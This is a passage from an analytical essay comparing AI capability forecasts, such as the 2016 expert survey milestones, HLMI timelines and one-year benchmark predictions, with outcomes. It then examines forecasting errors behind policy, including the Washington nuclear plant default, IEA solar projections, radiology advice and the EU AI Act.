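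Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so thoroughly that we use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people are still fairly bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to outperform them.

A rival explanation is that AI learns fastest where it has many examples and an easy way to check its answers. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do as they fold a shirt. Even a thousand robots working around the clock would collect only a thousand years of experience in a year. A computer can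 check a chess game or a formal proof in seconds, but someone would still have to judge how well the robots folded the shirts.

Both explanations predict that laundry will be hard for machines, but they differ on vision. Sight is ancient, so on Moravec's account it should be among the last skills that machines acquire. Yet programs matched people on a standard test of sorting photographs around 2015, after researchers had labeled more than a million images for them to learn from. Advanced mathematics is a recent human skill, but programs took another decade to become good at it. The data explanation fits both cases better. It also implies that physical skills could improve quickly if engineers found an easy way to give machines more practice, such as a simulator that modeled cloth realistically.

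Selective attention may also explain part of the paradox. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling daytime photographs from nighttime ones, and others are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Neither kind seems paradoxical, so people don't collect examples of them. A fairer test would use a list of tasks written before the results were known, such as the one in a 2016 survey.

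### Ten milestones from the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey covered 32 narrow tasks and several whole occupations. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year.

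Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In the table, the expected year is when the average curve reaches 50 percent. The third column shows the second group's median answer for ten years, as reported in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The last column does not come from the survey, and several of its entries are judgments.

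| Milestone | Expected year | Chance given for 2026 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 70% | Reached in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | 55% | Not shown at that speed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 50% | Reached about 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 25% | Reached about 2023 |
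| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | 50% | On some routes only |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | 30% | Not reached |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 1% | No known case |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Reached in 2025 |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | 5% | Not reached |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | 5% | Disputed |

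Ten milestones make 45 pairs, but 16 of them can't be scored. In 15, neither milestone has clearly arrived, and in the other, AI mastered translation and school essays too close together to say which came first. The researchers ordered 23 of the remaining 29 pairs correctly, or 79 percent. The RAND panels of 1964 got 82 percent right by the same kind of count.

As in 1964, some of the pairs were easy. Nine of the 23 correct pairs include poker, and an AI system beat professionals at one form of the game only months after the survey. Without poker, 14 of the remaining 20 pairs are correct.

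All six mistakes involve either laundry folding, which the researchers expected too early, or the Putnam competition, which they expected far too late. In five of them, they put physical or face-to-face work ahead of mental work, and in the sixth, they put the bestselling novel just ahead of the Putnam.

The score depends on how one treats the disputed cases:

- If AI can already do mathematical research at the required level, the score falls to 23 of 34, or 68 percent.
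- If a laboratory could now write a bestseller, the score is 25 of 34. The test is awkward because sales also depend on marketing and on the author's fame.
- If the driverless trucks that began carrying freight in 2025 count as doing the job, the score rises to 28 of 34, or 82 percent.
- If a well-funded laboratory could now match a store employee at folding laundry, the score is also 28 of 34.

AI Impacts warns against comparing tasks with occupations, because respondents gave later dates when asked about occupations. Leaving out the three occupations in the table changes the score only slightly, to 13 of 17. If respondents had been asked about driving a truck as a task, they might have given a date even earlier than 2027, making the contrast with the Putnam even greater.

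The table has 16 scorable pairs that match a mental task with a physical or face-to-face one. A forecaster who followed Moravec's paradox and always put the mental task first would have got all 16 right, while the researchers got 11. The paradox was almost thirty years old when they made their forecasts, so applying it isn't pure hindsight, although the choice of milestones is. It also doesn't predict the order of two mental tasks or two physical ones.

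The forecasts of dates were worse than the forecasts of order. The chances that respondents gave for 2026 add up to about three of the ten milestones, and four arrived. But respondents often misjudged which ones would arrive, and their Brier score is 0.245, hardly better than always saying 50 percent. The Putnam alone accounts for more than a third of that score, and counting mathematical research as reached would worsen the score to 0.34.

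### Mathematics against physical work

In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. The model might have benefited from solutions that were already public, but AI has progressed just as fast on unpublished problems.

The best evidence on unpublished problems is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, which runs it, reports that the best score rose from 24 percent at the end of 2024 to about 41 percent a year later. On the hardest tier, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42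 percent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, but the corrections could plausibly explain only a small part of the rise.

The survey's milestone for mathematical research was much more demanding than FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. It required AI to choose its own theorems and routinely prove them without help, at the standard of top journals. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts that bears on this milestone, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the 722 include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors.

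A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to decide whether it is interesting and new. Journals often take a year or more to referee a paper, so few of these manuscripts could have passed peer review by the end of 2026. Outsiders also can't run the model, so they can't tell how many attempts failed or how much people helped choose the problems. The milestone may well have been reached more than thirty years early, but confirming this would take acceptances from several top journals for theorems the model proposed itself.

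AI has progressed more slowly at physical work. The American company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put a human observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. Truck drivers also deal with bad weather, city streets, loading docks and breakdowns. Robots from several companies have folded clothes in demonstrations since 2024, usually more slowly than people. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins University robot performed part of a gallbladder removal by itself, on organs from dead pigs. In METR's comparison of domains, Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly than AI did in mathematics and software.

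Experts were slow to change their minds about which capabilities would come first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Respondents still expected AI to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years and to prove publishable theorems in 22. When asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs.

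In 2016, AI researchers had similarly expected AI to take over surgeons' jobs decades before their own. Anthropic says its models now lead a quarter of its AI research. This doesn't prove that the models could do the whole job, but robots don't lead a quarter of the operations in any hospital. Researchers may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate because they know its difficulties better than those of other jobs, such as wiring a house.

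### What the first scoring found

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey six and a half years later. He used the answers of respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities, and he allowed a year for a laboratory to implement each feasible task. He judged that ten milestones had arrived, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. The researchers had judged the overall pace well. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and about 0.29 if the waits had been divided by 1.5.

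To test whether the researchers also knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than average. His tables show that he rounded nearly all the forecasts down, leaving 24 milestones at 10 percent, seven at 50 percent and one at 90 percent. With those numbers, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers' knowledge of the order therefore improved their score modestly, by about 0.06.

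Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would arrive, and so gave each a 31 percent chance, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. Levermore acknowledges that rounding hurt the researchers' score somewhat, so less rounding would probably put them slightly ahead.

His individual judgments show where the predicted order was wrong. The researchers had given eight milestones at least an even chance of arriving by then, and four of them did. The four that didn't were folding laundry, winning at *StarCraft 2*, winning at *Angry Birds* and learning Atari games in twenty minutes. Six of the 24 milestones they considered less likely also arrived, including writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Progress had been faster than expected in text and code, and slower in robotics and games.

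The games are an exception to Moravec's paradox, since playing them doesn't require a body, but they partly fit the data explanation. The Atari milestone allowed only twenty minutes of practice, and the *StarCraft* milestone required the program to play from a video of the screen, so both ruled out some of AI's usual advantages.

Levermore calls his judgments somewhat subjective, and a laboratory might have reached a milestone without announcing it. The word "feasible" makes grading harder still, because a grader can confirm that a machine has done something but can hardly prove that no laboratory could have done it within a year if it had tried.

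### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The surveys also included questions about two milestones at the end of the sequence. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption.

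An occupation consists of tasks, so all occupations should become automatable no later than all tasks. In every survey, however, respondents expected all occupations to become automatable much later than all tasks. The first three rows below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 results. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

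| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The wording of the question accounts for much of this. In each survey, different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to estimate when machines could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering difficult examples may have made full automation seem further away. In 2016, among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within twenty years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations.

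Grace and colleagues suggest several other possible causes. Some respondents may have assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks don't. Others may have answered the occupation question as if it asked when employers would adopt the machines. The HLMI question, unlike the occupation question, also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They say they don't know which of these causes matters most.

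In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what the respondents think the world will look like between the two dates. Taken literally, their answers describe several decades in which machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still can't take over every job. Few respondents probably believe that, since hardly any of them saw both questions. The two dates are better understood as poor measurements of roughly the same thing.

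Smaller changes in wording also shift the forecast dates. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The headline year of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this year also depends on which curve the analyst fits to each answer and how they combine the curves.

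Respondents' forecasts for individual tasks and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also moved in opposite directions. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrow tasks in the 2016 and 2023 surveys and found that experts in 2023 expected 15 of them later than experts in 2016 had. Yet they expected HLMI, which requires all of those tasks, 14 years earlier. Both changes could be right if progress on the hardest tasks had become more likely, but it is at least as likely that people answer the question about HLMI based on their general mood about AI.

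The order within one set of questions is more stable. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. But both groups, and those who had studied in Europe, put surgeons well after truck drivers and retail salespeople, and AI researchers last. They differed only in that the Asian group put retail ahead of trucks, by about two months. A change in wording or general optimism shifts all the dates in a set together, so the order stays the same. Despite agreeing, all three groups may turn out to be wrong about AI researchers.

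The 2024 survey raises the same doubts. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analyzed 1,580 responses, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published. The 2042 date therefore reflects what academic researchers thought before most of the recent progress in mathematics and software.

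### Forecasts for a single year

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about how they expected AI to change during 2025. Most respondents with AI experience were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

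| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
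| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 points for a forecast of no change. The forecasters did not show skill at ordering the benchmarks, because their predicted ranking was the same as the ranking at the start. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

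The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because of flaws in the test. Epoch AI doubted this at the time, since other analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10 percent of the problems. But in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that hadn't memorized the expected answers could hardly have scored above 84 percent, which is below the forecast of 88 percent. Nobody could have known about this limit from the trend in scores.

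The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance that the level for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement, would do the same. Both levels rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, though the forecasters gave this only a 30 percent chance. Many had argued that AI was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat, but the level could also rise if AI gave useful help to someone with basic training, and they underestimated how soon that would happen. OpenAI's ratings depend on its own decisions as well as on measurements, so the forecasters were partly predicting how cautious the company would be.

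The forecasters also underestimated AI revenue, even though they were the people most convinced that AI would change the world quickly. Actual revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed revenue would grow two to three times in a year, which would give at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. It actually grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters also expected public concern about technology to grow far more than it did.

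### Expert panels and AI 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the panel's April survey for METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Their median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

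The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months requires a doubling about every seven months. Going from there to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so reaching it in 2030 would mean that each doubling took about two and a half years. Experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many of them treated the distant question separately and gave a date that felt far enough away. METR added a much stronger model to its chart on May 8, before the survey closed, so some of the answers were out of date within weeks.

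The panelists also disagree widely with one another. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent. The Millennium Prize Problems are open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. The prize rules require a published proof to stand for two years, so even a correct solution could not qualify before late 2028.

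Some of the panel's other figures are easy to misread. A discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a question about which of several scenarios the world would most resemble in 2030. The average expert thought that 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The report at first mistakenly presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader objected. Because the answer depends on future opinion, scoring the forecasts measures how well experts predict one another.

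*AI 2027* is a more detailed and bolder forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the story, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take about 35 months, until about March 2028.

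Since then they have moved back toward their original date. Their November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They deserve credit for writing forecasts that others can check and for publishing an unflattering grade, but they graded themselves. A predicted date that moves later and then back within a year is also of little use for planning. The story's order of events, in which AI automates programming before the rest of research and research before most other jobs, has needed much less revision than its dates.

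### Scores, dates, order and effects

Forecasters have done best at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. That was also the easiest task, because the tests already existed, recent scores showed a trend, and a year leaves little time for surprises. There is no record of equally careful benchmark forecasts made ten years earlier, when most of today's benchmarks didn't exist.

The ten milestones from 2016 allow a fairer comparison of dates and order, because the same people forecast both over the same ten years. Their dates were little better than a coin toss, but they ordered about four in five pairs of milestones correctly. This is partly because misjudging the overall pace makes the dates wrong without changing the order. However, many of the 29 pairs share milestones, and every ordering mistake involved at least one of two badly misjudged milestones, so the true advantage of order over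 dates could be larger or smaller than it looks.

Forecasts of the order were least reliable when they compared different kinds of work. Mathematics and laundry don't share a source of training data or a way of checking the result, so a breakthrough in one didn't help with the other. Companies then directed their money and computing power to the kinds of work where AI systems could practice easily. A forecaster in 2016 could have known that proofs are easy to check and folded shirts aren't, but would have found it much harder to foresee how much checking would matter.

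Forecasts of AI's effects have a thinner and more mixed record than forecasts of benchmark scores. Within one year, forecasters erred in opposite directions on revenue and public concern, so no single correction for optimism would have fixed both. Benchmarks have a known scale and a recent history, whereas AI's effects depend on what customers buy, what employers reorganize and what voters notice. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on these effects, which would at least give future forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

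## Which assumptions about the future have led to poor policy?

A wrong forecast does the most harm when someone builds a power plant or writes a law because of it. To blame the forecast, we need evidence that the people in charge relied on it. That evidence is strong for the nuclear plants that utilities in the American Northwest started building in the 1970s. The evidence is weaker or the damage was smaller in more recent cases involving solar power, radiology and the European Union's AI law.

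### A trend continues unchanged

American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year for decades after the Second World War, doubling every ten years. A nuclear plant took about a decade to plan and build, so utilities had to decide early whether the trend would last.

In the Northwest, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold power from dams on the Columbia River to local utilities. Good dam sites were running out, and Bonneville warned repeatedly of shortages. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which built plants for the region's public utilities, had already taken on three nuclear plants when it agreed in 1974 to build two more, plants 4 and 5. In June 1976 Bonneville announced that by the mid-1980s it could not meet the growth in its customers' needs. The next month 88 utilities agreed to pay for plants 4 and 5, even if the Supply System never finished them.

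The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later investigated. Its *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988) describes how forecasts of the region's power use fell year after year. The table gives some of the predictions the SEC collected for average power use in 1981–82, in megawatts. The last column is calculated from these predictions.

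| Year of forecast | Predicted use in 1981–82 | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | 27% |
| 1976 | 18,234 | 21% |
| 1978 | 17,555 | 16% |
| 1980 | 16,993 | 12% |
| 1981 | 16,105 | 7% |
| Actual use | 15,105 | |

In 1974, forecasters expected electricity use to grow by 5.3 percent a year between 1978–79 and 1981–82, but it grew by 0.9 percent. Their error for 1981–82 was more than twice the 1,700 megawatts that plants 4 and 5 were likely to produce.

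By May 1981 the estimated cost of the two plants had risen from $2.25 billion to almost $12 billion, and the Supply System halted construction. It canceled both plants in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that utilities in the state had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts. Two months later the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

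The forecasts influenced the decision to build. The SEC's staff concluded that the predicted shortages were the reason for the plants. GAO's *Bonneville Power Administration And Rural Electrification Administration Actions And Activities* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors, found that a number of utilities considered Bonneville's 1976 notice a strong factor in their decision to sign. GAO also said nobody could measure the size of that effect. Some utilities also wanted to own large plants and depend less on Bonneville, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body.

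The link between the forecasts and the default is less clear. The court's ruling was the immediate cause, and rising costs and high interest rates had stopped construction two years earlier. By the last bond sale, 45 cents of every dollar the Supply System borrowed went to interest. Still, the utilities would have had more reason to continue the projects if they had badly needed the power.

Hardly anyone had checked the forecast. Each utility predicted its own demand, and a regional committee added up the predictions, checking only for arithmetic mistakes. Bonneville helped many small utilities prepare their predictions and then received the committee's total, so it was partly relying on its own judgment. If a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility might include the factory's demand, and the total would then count it more than once.

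Some utilities also ignored the effect of price on demand, even though the building program was itself raising prices. Bonneville, which was paying for plants 1 to 3, raised its rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, by 107, 61, 54 and 22 percent. Its power became more than six times as expensive, before adjusting for inflation. Price explains only part of the shortfall in demand, because use had fallen below the forecast before the first increase, and the economy was weak in the early 1980s.

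Better predictions were available before the 88 utilities signed. *Energy 1990*, a study for the city of Seattle published in January 1976, predicted that people would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace some new plants. The city council voted that July to stay out of plants 4 and 5. A consultant also told Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it in new nuclear plants. Bonneville did not release the consultant's report until October, after the utilities had signed, though reporters had already learned its conclusions.

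Utilities elsewhere made the same mistake. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that the industry's national forecasts from 1974 onward were too high and that forecasters lowered their growth forecast every year. A chart from NREL, a federal energy laboratory, shows that the utilities' ten-year forecast of demand growth fell from 5.7 percent a year in 1977 to 2 percent in 1992. Over a decade, demand rises by 74 percent at the first rate and 22 percent at the second. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that the industry did not expect the economy to slow and failed to allow for higher electricity prices. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power producer, had 17 nuclear units under construction in 1978 and had deferred eight of them by 1982.

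### Growth is linear

For years, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would install about the same number of solar panels every year, so total solar capacity would rise in a straight line. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that future installations would stay at about that level.

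Solar power grew much faster than expected. The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to IEA data reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Earlier expectations appear in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, which gives a critic's reading of the IEA's 2015 *World Energy Outlook*, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

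| Published | Source of the projection | Expected yearly additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | IEA, main scenario | Below the 2013 level (roughly 40 GW) until at least 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2018 | IEA, main scenario | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm | A peak of 120 to 125 GW through 2024 | About 135 GW in 2020 |

The IEA defends its *Outlook* by saying that it contains scenarios, "none of which is a forecast" (*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). The main scenario described a world in which governments carried out the policies they had already announced. Governments later adopted more, so a gap between the scenario and the outcome does not necessarily mean the IEA made a mistake.

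This defense explains only some of the gap. Solar also grew in ways that required no new policy. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that the IEA raised its expectations for China by 45 percent in 2021, partly because more projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies. Wood Mackenzie and BloombergNEF publish forecasts rather than scenarios, and theirs were too low as well. A scenario that is too low year after year also misleads readers who use it as a forecast.

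Decisions caused by the low projections are hard to find. Carbon Brief's *IEA* describes the *Outlook* as one of the most influential annual publications on energy, but that doesn't show that any particular government built the wrong thing. A minister who believed the projections might have approved gas plants that solar later made unnecessary, while another might have raised solar subsidies because the industry seemed to need help. So although the IEA's projections are good evidence of a bad assumption, they are weak evidence that it led to bad policy.

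Assuming constant percentage growth would also cause problems. Yearly solar additions grew by about 35 percent a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate the world would add some 3,660 gigawatts in 2031 alone. The IEA now expects about 3,600 gigawatts for the whole period from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That averages 600 a year, so the agency is again predicting that additions will stay level, this time in a report it presents as a forecast.

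The IEA may be right this time that solar additions will level off. pv magazine reports that one of the 2025 scenarios also had additions staying level, mainly because fitting so much solar power into electricity grids is getting harder. China, the largest market, has also changed its renewable energy policies, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). Every S-curve slows eventually, and the agency's earlier errors are weak evidence about when this one will.

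### Doing a task means replacing the job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hinton was partly right about the task. In 2023, Lång and colleagues reported that radiologists who used AI in a Swedish breast cancer screening trial found at least as many cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. But the job did not disappear. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year and that radiologists earned 48 percent more on average than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* the same year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not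 the direction.

Besides interpreting images, radiologists plan examinations, advise other doctors, perform procedures and teach. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) observed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work, the other 64 percent would remain, so each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients. If the number of scans grew by 5 percent a year, the hospitals would need their original number of radiologists again after about nine years. Cheaper and faster readings might also lead doctors to order more scans.

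Employment of radiologists would fall if AI took over most of their other work as well as reading scans, or if it quickly took over reading while the number of scans stayed level. The hiring figures for 2025 come from hospitals that used AI mostly as an assistant, so they can't show what will happen with much more capable systems.

Hospitals and medical schools did not follow Hinton's advice, so it did limited harm, though it may have discouraged some students from choosing radiology. In a Canadian survey that Gong and colleagues published in 2019, about one in six of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of worries about AI. Many other people were making similar predictions, and the survey doesn't show how many of these students had heard Hinton's.

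Following the advice would have been risky because an American doctor needs about five years after medical school to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017 and resumed in 2022, they would have had almost no new radiologists until 2027.

### A technology keeps its present form

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that classified AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants or grading exams would be high-risk, so its makers would have to test it, document it and let people oversee it. Makers of spam filters would have almost no legal duties.

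This approach suits products that each do one thing, as most AI products did in 2021, but it doesn't suit a general-purpose model well, because the same model can grade exams, write software and answer medical questions. The Commission had some warning, since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already do many different language tasks.

The drafters knew that AI would change, so their proposal let the Commission add new AI techniques to the law's definition of AI, and new uses to the high-risk list within eight areas such as education and employment. But the new development was a different kind of product, a model with no set purpose until someone chose one, and the proposal provided no way to put duties on such a model before then.

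EU governments began working on rules for general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT made the issue urgent. The final law of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for serious dangers.

The assumption clearly affected the first draft, because the whole classification depended on it. It did much less damage than the electricity forecasts did, because lawmakers added a chapter to fill the gap before the rules applied to anyone. The main harm was probably that they had to write that chapter in a hurry.

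The compute threshold also depends on the assumption that a model's abilities follow from the computing power used to train it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 operations three years later, far below the threshold. The threshold can still identify the largest new models, but if it is meant to catch models with abilities that seemed dangerous in 2023, it will miss the small ones. The Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

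In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, days before the first of them would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lawmakers had set a fixed date for the duties and assumed that the standards would be finished in time, so the delay is weak evidence of changes in AI.

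### A detailed story is likelier than a plain one

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

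These answers can't both be right, because relations would be suspended in every case where both events happened. A suspension must therefore be at least as likely as both events together. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They found the same pattern when students estimated the chance of a flood that would drown more than a thousand people. The students gave a higher average probability to such a flood in California following an earthquake than to one somewhere in North America.

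Suppose an invasion of Poland had a 2 percent chance, and a suspension had a 20 percent chance if the invasion happened and a 0.1 percent chance if it didn't:

P(invasion and suspension) = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%

P(suspension) = 0.4% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

The invasion makes a suspension 200 times as likely, but the detailed story is still less likely than the plain one.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a plausible cause made the outcome seem more likely than it was. But the group whose version didn't mention Poland may not have thought of it, which would have made their estimate too low. A detailed scenario can therefore help forecasters notice one way an outcome could happen, as long as they remember that it could also happen in other ways.

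The same arithmetic applies to plans. For plants 4 and 5 to go as planned, demand had to grow, costs had to stay within budget, investors had to keep buying bonds and courts had to uphold the contracts. If each condition had an 80 percent chance, given that the others held, the chance of all four would be 41 percent. In its own 1980 risk analysis, the Supply System estimated only a 20 percent chance that its budgets would be sufficient. Using that figure for the cost condition lowers the chance of all four to 10 percent.

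### What the forecasters held fixed

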